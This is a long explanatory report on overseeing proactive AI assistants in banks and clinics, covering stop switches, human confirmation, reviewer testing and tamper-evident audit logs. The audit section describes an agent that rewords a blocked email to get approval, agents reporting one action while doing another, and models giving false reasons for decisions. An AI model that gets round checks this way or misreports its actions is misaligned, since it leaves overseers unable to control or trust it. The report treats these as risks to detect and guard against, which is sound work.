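Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions first appeared, but the limit could not block orders. Before Knight stopped the orders, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its monitoring screen did not show the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the growing positions but could not quickly find the cause.

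Knight also had no clear instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system, so technicians tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new software from the other seven servers, which had been working correctly, and this activated Power Peg on those servers too.

A bank should disconnect a faulty assistant before looking for the cause. The surest way is to disable the assistant's login in the payment system, which works even if the assistant does not respond to commands. This is another reason to give the assistant its own login, since disabling one it shared with the clerk would lock out the clerk too.

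The switch should work automatically if something is clearly wrong. The SEC noted that Knight had no control to compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it. A bank could make a similar comparison and stop its assistant if it tries to make more payments than there are approved invoices. After a false alarm, staff would have to process the invoices themselves until someone restored the login.

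One named person should be responsible for testing the switch and arranging cover during absences. Many banks may not be ready for this. CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents* cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of 230 banking professionals, in which 72 percent named kill switches or reporting AI failures to regulators as their least-prepared area. Because the answer combined the two, the survey doesn't show how many banks doubt they could shut down a malfunctioning AI system, though CIMCON, a software vendor, concludes that nearly three in four do.

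### An invoice and a refill, step by step

Suppose a fraudster sends the bank a $1,900 invoice in the cleaning company's name, and a colleague has already put the fraudster's account number in the supplier file. At the clinic, a patient requests more lisinopril through the website, and the pharmacy requests the same refill an hour later. The assistant has drafted one prescription and is about to draft another.

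| Protection | Invoice with changed bank details | Duplicate refill |
|---|---|---|
| Login and permissions | The assistant can enter the payment but not release it. A claim in the email that someone has confirmed the account changes nothing | The assistant can draft the prescription but not sign it |
| Amount and rate limits | Passes, because the limit is $2,000 | Passes, because the clinic is below its daily limit for drafts |
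| Fixed rules | Matches the supplier file, which now contains the false number, but fails because the bank has never paid this account | Passes the dose, allergy and patient checks. Fails the duplicate check if that check includes unsigned drafts |
| Staging and second check | Stays unreleased. A second check at release finds no record of a call to the supplier | If a second draft gets through, it fails at signing because the doctor has just signed the first |
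| Delay | Gives the real supplier three days to answer the notice | Adds little, because a delay does not remove the duplicate |
| Reversal | May recover the money, depending on the payment type | The clinic can cancel the second prescription before the patient collects it |
| Stop switch | Not triggered by one invoice, but several changed accounts in a day could trigger it | Not triggered by one refill, but a series of duplicates could trigger it |

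The comparison with past payments is the most important check for the invoice, because the false account number would pass if the bank used only the supplier file. Similarly, a duplicate check that looks only at signed prescriptions would miss the two drafts, since neither is signed yet. The duplicate check should also compare active ingredients, because the two requests might use different brand names.

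The outdated warfarin prescription from the earlier example would pass the dose, allergy and patient checks because the old dose is within the normal range and none of these checks reads the doctor's free-text note.

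## Human confirmation that catches mistakes

Confirmation is a person's approval of one specific action before it takes effect. It is the last chance to stop the outdated warfarin draft, and only someone who has read the doctor's latest note can do so. But people often approve actions without noticing what is wrong with them. Confirmation without careful reading can be worse than none if it leads the bank or clinic to relax its other checks.

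### What the reviewer needs to see

A useful confirmation prompt shows the action, its target, how it differs from the usual case, the evidence that the user wants it, and any irreversible effects.

| What to show | Supplier payment | Warfarin refill |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Release $1,900 today | Place a draft for 5 mg a day in the doctor's queue |
| Target | The cleaning company's name and full account number | The patient's name, birth date and record number |
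| What differs from the usual case | The account changed on Tuesday, and the bank has never paid the new one | The doctor has added a test result and a note since the last prescription |
| Evidence for the inferred intent | An invoice that matches the contract. No record of a call to the supplier | A request from the pharmacy. The dose comes from the last prescription, not the new note |
| What nobody can undo | The bank may be unable to recall the money | Nothing yet, but a correction may come too late once the patient collects the tablets |

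The changed account is the only visible sign of fraud, so the prompt should show it at the top of the screen, above the details that match. The prompt should also leave out weak evidence, such as the eleven releases the clerk made in earlier months, because listing them would make the twelfth look safer than it is.

The confirmation screen should take its facts from the payment system or patient record, because the assistant's description of its own work may be wrong. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent error was that an agent listed one action but carried out another. In one travel booking, the agent listed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

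A written explanation from the assistant is a poor substitute for evidence. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, people defer to AI output more when it is harder to verify. Explanations do not reliably prevent this and can increase trust in a wrong answer. For the warfarin refill, a link to the dose line in the doctor's note would help the nurse more than a paragraph on why the draft is probably right.

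### Where to put confirmations in a long task

Entering an invoice may take a dozen steps. The assistant saves no time if the clerk has to confirm each one, but if the clerk confirms only the result, one early mistake can spoil all the later steps.

Zhou and colleagues treat the placement of confirmation checkpoints as a scheduling problem. They found that users typically check the result and, if it is wrong, go back through the steps to find the first error. Users then tell the agent how to correct it and wait while the agent redoes the rest. Their model estimates how long this process will take for each possible set of checkpoints.

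Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *confirm*(*j*) + *P*(no error) × *V*(*j*) + Σ *P*(first error at *m*) × [*diagnose*(*i*+1 to *m*) + *correct*(*m*) + *redo*(*m* to *j*) + *V*(*m*−1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and *V* is the shortest expected time from a given step to the end. If each step has its own probability of being right, *P*(no error) is the product of those probabilities. For example, ten steps that are each 90 percent likely to be right have a 35 percent chance of all being right. A program works backwards from the last step to find the best next checkpoint from each position.

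Forty-eight people tested the schedule by supervising simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Everyone tried both the model's checkpoints and a single confirmation at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.5 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors. Checkpoints cut the time taken by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and about 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when the error came late. This supports confirming the patient or supplier at the start, since a wrong choice there makes every later step wrong.

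The experiment measured time, and its agents made far more mistakes than a bank would accept. Six of each participant's seven tasks contained an error, so people had good reason to look for one. With a very reliable assistant, hardly any checks would save time under the same model. Suppose a task has eight steps, each 99.9 percent reliable and 20 seconds long. A 10-second check halfway through would find an error about four times in a thousand and save 80 seconds of repeated work each time, for an average saving of about a third of a second per check.

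That reasoning is sound for a shopping cart, where a mistake only means spending time to redo the task. But the formula has no term for money that a bank cannot recover or for a patient's bleeding. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. A bank or clinic can use the model to schedule checks for convenience, then add a mandatory check immediately before any step it cannot reverse.

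### Three approvals of one wrong payment

On August 11, 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It instead sent them nearly $894 million, most of it the bank's own money, after three people had approved the transaction.

According to Judge Jesse Furman's 2021 ruling in the case, staff had to pay the interest by setting up the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, then diverting the principal to an internal account. The software required them to enter that account in three fields, "front," "fund" and "principal." A contractor in India filled in only "principal." A second contractor checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed one field was enough, and the manager wrote that the principal was going to the internal account.

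The software displayed a standard warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning did not give the amount. Since the interest was supposed to leave the bank, the warning matched what the staff expected. A screen that showed $894 million going out beside the $7.8 million due would have given them a discrepancy to notice.

Staff discovered the error the next day, but some lenders refused to return about $500 million. Furman ruled that they could keep it. Citibank won on appeal in September 2022, more than two years after the payment, as *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win in $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022) reports. The appeal judges found that the lenders had enough warning signs that they should have asked about the payment, and that Revlon did not yet owe them the principal.

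Citibank's procedure required three people, one more than ordinary dual control. But the second and third reviewers looked at the same screen as the first and misunderstood how it worked in the same way. A reviewer who knew only that the lenders should receive $7.8 million, and compared that amount with the total about to be sent, would have been more independent.

### 711 warnings in one box

A second Citigroup error involved a screen that gave too many warnings. On May 2, 2022, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) issued when it fined the firm, the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value, which created a $444 billion order.

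The trader checked one figure, which should have shown the order's value. A price feed was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them. If software cannot calculate a value, it should leave the field blank and not proceed.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the UK's bank supervisor, says that 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The rest were soft warnings, and one click dismissed them all. The warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list. Because the price was missing, it showed only that the system could not find the value.

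The hard blocks stopped $248 billion of the order. A final confirmation showed that about $196 billion remained, roughly 3,400 times what the trader intended, and the trader clicked "OK." Other controls suspended most of the orders, but the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest 14 minutes later. It lost $48 million, and the two regulators fined it a combined £61.6 million.

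The final confirmation was short and gave the correct total, so better wording alone might not have prevented the error. The trader only had to click, seconds after another box had required the same action. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the total order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since 2013.

The firm already had evidence that its traders were ignoring warnings. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up about price limits and later explained that traders saw it frequently. The Prudential Regulation Authority also notes that internal audits that year found managers were not monitoring how traders overrode soft limits in parts of the equities business. A bank with a proactive assistant should monitor how reviewers handle the assistant's proposals, for example by counting how many each reviewer approves within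 two seconds.

### Alerts that clinicians override

People pay less attention to warnings after seeing too many of them. Hospitals have the most experience with this problem, which they call alert fatigue. At one Canadian hospital, clinicians received 850,672 medication alerts in 2023, more than 2,300 a day, and overrode 98 percent of them (Schneider, Punjani and colleagues, 2026, *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*).

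Many of those overrides were probably correct. The researchers note that many alerts about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rest on theory or very weak data. But clinicians may stop distinguishing good alerts from bad ones. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians miss alerts that could prevent harm.

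Clinicians accept alerts more often when the alerts are more specific. Some patients inherit a reduced ability to break down certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, and *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined alerts that appeared only for these patients. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 alerts, or 63 percent. They accepted only 40 percent when the patient had taken such a drug before, perhaps because it had seemed to cause no trouble.

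How well an alert works also depends on what it requires the doctor to do. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at a specialist hospital in Shanghai. Software checked the prescriptions against written rules and flagged 123,914 as inappropriate.

| Type of alert | What the doctor had to do | Alerts | Share of prescriptions stopped |
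|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 97% |

The hospital did not assign the levels at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of mistake at each level. For example, doctors often corrected a dose but rarely changed a prescription flagged for the wrong indication (the condition it was meant to treat). Still, an alert that stops 1 percent of prescriptions is mostly an interruption, and a clinic would lose little by removing it.

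Human review of the warnings was weak. When a doctor gave a reason for a prescription, the software sent it to a pharmacist if one was online, and issued it if the pharmacist did not respond within 30 seconds. More than a fifth of the 1,384 reviews timed out. An assistant that treated silence as approval would have the same flaw.

### When the wrong answer looks plausible

An assistant's proposal is harder to judge than a drug alert because it usually looks like finished, competent work, which encourages automation bias.

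*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82 to 46 percent. A routine that an assistant has learned also tends to be right many times before its first exception.

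Training in AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult a language model's advice. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received only correct advice.

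Evidence from more realistic settings is weaker. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 doctors interview 260 simulated patients. With an AI assistant's suggestions, the doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three 75 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent without. When the assistant was wrong, 56 percent of the doctors who saw its suggestion gave the same wrong answer, but so did 39 percent of those who did not see it. The difference could be due to chance. (One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.)

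*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial that found no sign of doctors copying a chatbot's assessments. Their notes were similar whether or not the chatbot had interviewed the patient first. However, the comparison tested for systematic changes across many notes, so it could easily miss an occasional wrong suggestion that a doctor accepted.

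Together, these studies suggest that AI advice can improve doctors' average performance while making them worse at catching its mistakes. So a clinic can't infer from better overall results that its reviewers are paying attention.

Approval rates don't show whether confirmation catches mistakes either. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 93 percent of permission requests. New users let it work without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent, though experienced users also interrupted it more often. Some of this may be justified trust. If 99 percent of an assistant's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent of them and one who never looks approves 100 percent.

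### Making the reviewer supply the answer

The best evidence on how to design a confirmation comes from a randomised trial that Adelman and colleagues published in 2013. It studied wrong-patient orders, which occur when a doctor opens the wrong record and orders a drug or test for the wrong person. To detect these errors, the researchers looked for orders that a doctor placed, quickly withdrew and then placed again for a different patient. They telephoned doctors about 223 such events and confirmed that 170 were wrong-patient orders.

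The trial compared two safeguards with no safeguard across 4,028 clinicians and about 900,000 ordering sessions. One was an alert that showed the patient's identity, which the clinician had to confirm with a click. The other required the clinician to type the patient's initials, sex and age before ordering. The alert reduced the odds of a wrong-patient order by 16 percent, and typing reduced them by 40 percent.

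Typing probably works better because the clinician has to recall who the patient is, whereas anyone can click "yes" without reading. Typing added about seven seconds to a session, compared with half a second for the alert, but more than half of the errors remained. The method also misses mistaken orders that went unnoticed and were never withdrawn, which may do the most harm.

Later studies partly support these results. In 2015, Green and colleagues reported on five emergency departments that introduced an identity check with a compulsory 2.5-second delay. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30 percent at first and were still 25 percent lower after two years. The check took about an hour and a half of doctors' time for each wrong-patient order it prevented. The study was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial.

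Plausible safeguards can also fail. In a 2019 trial with more than 3,000 clinicians, Adelman and colleagues found that allowing only one open patient record at a time, rather than up to four, did not significantly reduce wrong-patient orders.

No equivalent trial has tested proactive assistants, but the principle is easy to apply. A clerk could type the last four digits of the supplier's account from the signed contract, and the software could compare them with the payment. A nurse could type the warfarin dose from the doctor's latest note before seeing the assistant's draft. The assistant must not fill in these fields or show the answer beside them, since the reviewer would then just copy it. Typing takes longer than clicking, so it makes sense only for tier 3 actions or for a person's own work on tier 4 actions.

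### How many mistakes get through

Suppose an assistant makes 300 proposals a day, 1 percent of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches 60 percent of the wrong ones. There are three wrong proposals a day, and the reviewer misses 40 percent of them:

300 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.6) = 1.2

That is 1.2 errors a day, or 300 in a year of 250 working days.

A second reviewer who also caught 60 percent of errors would reduce the number missed from 300 to 120 if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. The Revlon payment showed that they may not be. If the second reviewer misses every error the first one missed, the number stays at 300.

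A more accurate assistant may help less than expected, because people are worse at finding rare things. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Suppose the assistant in the example halved its error rate to 0.5 percent and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 60 to 20 percent as a result. The number of errors that got through would stay at 1.2 a day.

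Fewer prompts give the reviewer more time for each one, but then no one checks the other proposals for errors. Suppose 240 of the 300 proposals are easy to reverse and the bank stops asking the reviewer to confirm them. The remaining 60 contain two of the three daily errors, and the reviewer now catches 90 percent of those.

| Errors that get through in a year | 300 prompts a day, 60% caught | 60 prompts a day, 90% caught |
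|---|---|---|
| Hard to reverse | 200 | 50 |
| Easy to reverse | 100 | 250 |
| Total | 300 | 300 |

The same number of errors get through, but 150 fewer of them are the kind that does lasting harm. This improvement depends on the assumption that the reviewer's catch rate rises to 90 percent. If it stayed at 60 percent, the bank would let through as many serious errors as before and 150 more of the others. The bank should therefore measure the catch rate before and after removing prompts.

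### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

A bank or clinic can measure how well a reviewer catches mistakes by adding proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer stops. Airport security services do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags.

With two planted errors a day, a team would see 50 in five weeks. If it caught 30, its estimated catch rate would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 72 percent. That is precise enough to show that reviewers are missing many errors, but not to rank individual clerks, who would each see only a few.

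The planted errors should resemble mistakes the assistant makes, such as an old dose or a sister company's account. If they are all absurd, the catch rate will look too high. The reviewer should also see correct proposals that look unusual, because otherwise someone who rejects everything odd would score well while delaying a lot of legitimate work.

An error planted to test a reviewer must not take effect if the reviewer misses it. The payment system should block any payment that carries a hidden test marker, and the reviewer should learn of the test immediately after deciding. A clinic should use invented patients in a separate training queue, because a false dose in a real record could mislead another doctor. Reviewers can recognise a test more easily in a separate queue, so the clinic's measured catch rate will probably be higher than its catch rate for real errors.

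Staff should know that they will be tested with planted errors, but not when. The tests may improve attention by making errors less rare, but a bank should not count on this. If managers use the results to discipline people, reviewers may reject anything doubtful to protect themselves. The results are more useful for deciding whether to change the screen, reduce the number of prompts or withdraw the assistant's permission.

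### Responsibility without control

One objection to human confirmation is that it mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The reviewer has little influence over how the assistant works but takes the blame when it fails. The technology policy researcher Ben Green argues in a 2022 paper on government algorithms that people are generally unable to provide the oversight that policies expect. Requiring human oversight can then make a flawed system look acceptable.

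Clinicians have similar worries. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected agents to relieve them of routine administration but to add supervision and mental effort. One of the study's themes was "delegating action without delegating responsibility." These were mostly expectations about future systems, so they are better evidence of staff concerns than of actual effects.

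The ability to say no is a stronger safeguard when the reviewer has time to check each proposal. A doctor who gets ten unsigned drafts a day and knows the patients can reject a bad one. A clerk who gets 300 proposals a day is less likely to catch mistakes, because two minutes of real checking for each would take ten hours without a break. An employer who assigns that workload is accepting that some proposals will go unchecked, even if the procedure requires checking them all.

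Another reply is that institutions do get blamed. In the 2022 Citigroup case, the trader made the original mistake, but regulators fined the firm and criticised its missing limits, badly designed warnings and weak monitoring. A doctor has less protection, because doctors are personally and legally responsible for the prescriptions they sign, even if the clinic chose the software and set the pace of work.

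The objection is therefore strong against confirmation as many offices would run it, but it does not justify removing people from decisions about warfarin or large payments. Without the reviewer, all three daily errors in the example would get through instead of 1.2. The objection is a good reason to hold reviewers responsible only for decisions they control. To have that control, they need the evidence, enough time to read it, and the authority to refuse without having to explain themselves to someone whose target is speed.

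The process owner, who approved the routine, should be accountable for the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers miss 40 percent of planted errors, the owner learns this before anyone is harmed and can no longer blame the next missed error on one clerk's carelessness. A clinic can also limit how many drafts each doctor reviews per day, based on how long a proper review takes. Once a doctor reaches the limit, the assistant should stop drafting and leave further requests in the ordinary refill queue.

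## What the audit trail must record

If a wrong payment or prescription gets past the reviewer, someone who wasn't there has to work out how it happened, perhaps months later. From the audit trail alone, they should be able to establish what the assistant did, for which patient or supplier, on what evidence, and under whose authority, as well as what the approver saw on the screen.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a log omits a field that a rule depends on, an auditor can't decide whether the agent followed the rule, however many other events the log contains. For example, a clinic might require nurses to check each warfarin dose against the doctor's latest note. If the log shows that a nurse clicked "confirm" but not which note was on the screen, an auditor can't tell whether the nurse made that check.

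### Why ordinary logs fall short

Developers designed most application logs mainly to record people's commands. *Understanding the Importance of Audit Controls* (2017), a newsletter from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes user audit trails as records of login attempts, file access and commands the user directly initiates. Such a log works well enough when a nurse drafts a prescription refill, because an investigator can ask the nurse why.

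A log may contain the same line whether a user asked for a draft or a proactive assistant created it without a command. Giving the assistant its own login shows that software created the draft, but not why. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) proposes a standard design for agent logs that links each action to the request that triggered it. A proactive assistant often has no request to link to, so its log has to record what it observed and what it inferred.

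The log must also record the steps that led to an action. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) argues that harm comes from a sequence of steps rather than a single action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the rule. A bank would face the same question if its log showed two $7,500 payments but not the blocked $15,000 payment that came before them.

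### What to record

| Field | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Observations relied on, with the version of each record | To see whether the assistant had the latest facts |
| Learned routine and its version | To find every other case that the same fault affected |
| Inferred intent and confidence | To separate a wrong guess about what the user wanted from a right guess that the assistant carried out badly |
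| Alternatives rejected | To see whether the assistant considered asking or waiting |
| Model and policy versions | To rerun the case, and to judge it by the rules in force that day |
| Checks run and their results | To distinguish a check that passed from one that never ran |
| Permission relied on | To see who allowed this type of action, and until when |
| Confirmation as displayed | To see whether the approver could have noticed the problem |
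| Approver and time taken | To know who decided, and whether they had time to read the prompt |
| Action, with its exact values | To know the dose, or the amount and the account |
| Result | To separate what the assistant attempted from what happened |
| Any reversal | To know whether the error is still doing harm |

The audit trail must record the confirmation as it appeared on the user's screen, because a list of warnings doesn't show which ones were visible. A reviewer who had only a log of the 711 warnings in the Citigroup case might conclude that the trader had seen them all, although most were off the screen.

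An approval is also weak evidence if only the assistant recorded it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. The company's policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the document, and the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one. The click shows only that someone using that account confirmed something. A clinic's audit trail should therefore take the doctor's signature and the exact dose approved from the prescribing system, and a bank's should take the payment release and the exact account number approved from the payment system.

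### A sample entry for the warfarin refill

This invented entry follows the warfarin example, with the lower dose recorded only in the doctor's note.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task and time | R-20418, November 17, 2026, 2:06 p.m. |
| Patient and user | Patient 7731. Nurse N-14, with the refill queue open |
| What started the task | A pharmacy's request for more warfarin at 2:04 p.m. No instruction from the nurse |
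| Observations relied on | Last prescription, October 19: 5 mg a day. Blood test, November 10. Doctor's note, November 10, version 1: found but not read |
| Learned routine | Warfarin refill, version 3. Process owner: Dr. D-3 |
| Inferred intent | The nurse wants a refill draft at the last dose. Confidence: 96 percent, or 88 percent after recalibration |
| Alternatives rejected | Draft without asking: policy forbids this for warfarin. Leave the request in the queue: lower expected benefit |
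| Versions | Model build of October 28. Clinic policy 12. Dose rules 8 |
| Checks | Patient match, allergy, dose range and duplicate: passed. New note since the last prescription: flagged |
| Permission | P-31, drafts only, valid until December 31 |
| Confirmation as displayed | Patient's name and birth date, a link to the new note and an empty box for the dose. Image saved |
| Approver and time taken | Nurse N-14 opened the note, typed 4 mg and confirmed after 41 seconds |
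| Action | Changed the proposed dose from 5 mg to 4 mg and placed the unsigned draft in Dr. D-3's queue at 2:08 p.m. |
| Result | Dr. D-3 signed at 4:31 p.m. The pharmacy acknowledged the prescription at 4:32 p.m. |
| Reversal | None |

The prescription was correct, but the entry shows that the assistant had proposed the old dose. Four automatic checks missed the error, and only the nurse caught it, by reading the note. If the process owner finds the same correction in several other entries, version 3 of the routine needs to change.

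The software would write this entry as several lines under one task number, adding a line for each event. It should never fill in the result on an earlier line, because the protection described below depends on old lines staying unchanged.

### Suggestions that came to nothing

The log should include suggestions that staff declined, with the same fields and the person's reply. Without these records, nobody can check whether the assistant respected a refusal. They also help explain later harm. If a clerk dismissed a warning about a changed account and the bank then paid a fraudster, investigators need to see the warning as the clerk saw it.

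The log should also include unanswered prompts, actions that a fixed rule blocked, and plans the assistant dropped. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to record an agent's rejected plans and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

### Chaining entries with hashes

After an accident, someone may be tempted to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits visible. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a piece of data, and changing even one letter of the data produces a different hash. The chain works as follows:

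1. The software writes the first entry and calculates its hash.
2. It writes the second entry, adds the first entry's hash to it, and calculates a hash of the two together.
3. It does the same for every later entry. If *e*ₙ is the new entry and *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, the new hash is *h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ), where *H* is the hash function.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates every hash from the beginning. The first one that doesn't match shows where someone changed the log.
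5. At regular intervals, the organisation gives the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as an external auditor.

Suppose a patient bleeds, and someone then edits entry 500 to show that the nurse opened the doctor's note. The hash of entry 500 changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 501. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate entry 501 and everything after it, so the fifth step is essential. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026), which describes a system that checks and logs agents' actions, acknowledges that such a person could rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outsider holds the latest hash.

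Some vendors store these hashes on a blockchain, but a clinic doesn't need one. According to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a trusted timestamping service or an append-only log may provide similar protection, depending on who runs it.

### What a hash chain does not prove

A valid chain shows that nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them, but it can't show that the entries were true or that the software recorded everything.

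In tests on programming agents, Dai, Yang and colleagues (*Hearsay*, 2026) added a hash chain to one agent's log and made the surrounding software write false records. In 14 runs the software left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs.

Records can also be incomplete without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used programming agent, accepts only one command per reply. If the model sent several, the software rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Partly for this reason, replies were missing from 19 of 28 runs in one set of tests, and nothing in the logs indicated that they were missing.

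Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 logs. The AI reader that best told altered logs from clean ones flagged 49 percent of the altered logs and 5 percent of the clean ones. Human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered logs and 10 percent of the clean ones.

A second record, kept by different software, worked much better. The researchers stored a separate copy of the messages between the agent's software and the model, then compared it with the log in both directions. In the strictest test, with the rules fixed in advance, the comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check this way.

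Banks and clinics already have a second record of the assistant's most important actions. The payment system lists every payment made under the assistant's login, and the prescribing system lists every draft prescription. Each day, staff or a simple program should compare these lists with the assistant's log. If a payment has no log entry, the log is incomplete. If the log shows a payment that the payment system doesn't list, the payment failed or never happened. This comparison covers only actions that reached those systems, so it won't reveal a suggestion missing from the log.

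### Why the model's own explanation is weaker evidence

A language model writes an explanation of its actions in the same way as any other text, and the explanation can be convincing without describing what produced the decision. The audit trail therefore should not rely on asking the assistant why it acted and saving the answer.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose among short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. About 32 percent of the specific reasons were false because the profile contained the fact the model called missing. A bank's assistant could similarly say that it paid an invoice because no dispute was on file, even though one was.

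Models' reports about themselves are also unstable. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) found that models described their own state differently when a situation was reworded, even though the function stayed the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation may change the decision itself, and that the same model can explain the same input in different ways. If investigators request an explanation after an accident, it may therefore differ from the one the assistant would have given at the time.

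There is also good evidence that a model's explanations can help predict its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave in similar cases. For the best models, reading the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models which changes to a text would reverse their answer, and found that accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. However, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found no clear trend with size among commercial models.

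So explanations are worth saving as leads, but the log should label them as the model's statements. The "alternatives rejected" field should come from the software that compared the options, not from the model's account of the comparison.

Investigators can also experiment with recorded inputs. To find out whether a supplier's "final notice" influenced a payment, they can run the same model version on the saved inputs several times with the notice and several times without it. This is possible only if the vendor still offers it, so the contract should say how long that version will remain available.

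### The legal minimums

| Rule | What it requires | How long |
|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Clinics, hospitals and their vendors must record and examine activity in systems that hold patient information | Six years for required documentation. No stated period for raw logs |
| SEC Rules 17a-3 and 17a-4 | Brokerage firms must make and preserve specified records, including order tickets | Usually three or six years, the first two in an easily accessible place |
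| FINRA Rule 4511 | Brokerage firms must keep the records that FINRA's rules require | Six years if no other period applies |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep the logs they control | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |

HIPAA's *Technical safeguards* rule, published in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a unique identifier for each user and protection of patient information against improper alteration. HHS confirms that the rule doesn't specify what a log should contain or how often anyone should review it. An update proposed in January 2025 had a target date of May 2026, but EHR Association's *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) reports that the target is now July 2027.

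The six-year period comes from the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), which applies it to written policies and to any action or assessment that the Security Rule requires an organisation to document. It is less clear whether the period covers every line of a raw log. Six years is still a sensible default for a clinic's action records, but the clinic should keep them longer if state law requires it to keep the related medical record longer.

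Brokerage rules are more specific. Firms generally have to keep ledgers and customer account records for six years, and order tickets and customer complaints for three, according to CertFuel's study guide *Broker-Dealer Books and Records*. The SEC lets firms use either storage that nobody can overwrite or a system that logs every change and deletion with a timestamp. An order ticket must show whether the broker used discretion. The rules only require firms to record the people involved, so a firm should add the assistant's login and version. FINRA suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

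The broker rules don't cover a bank's own supplier payments, but anti-money-laundering rules require US banks to record most wire transfers of $3,000 or more and keep the records for five years.

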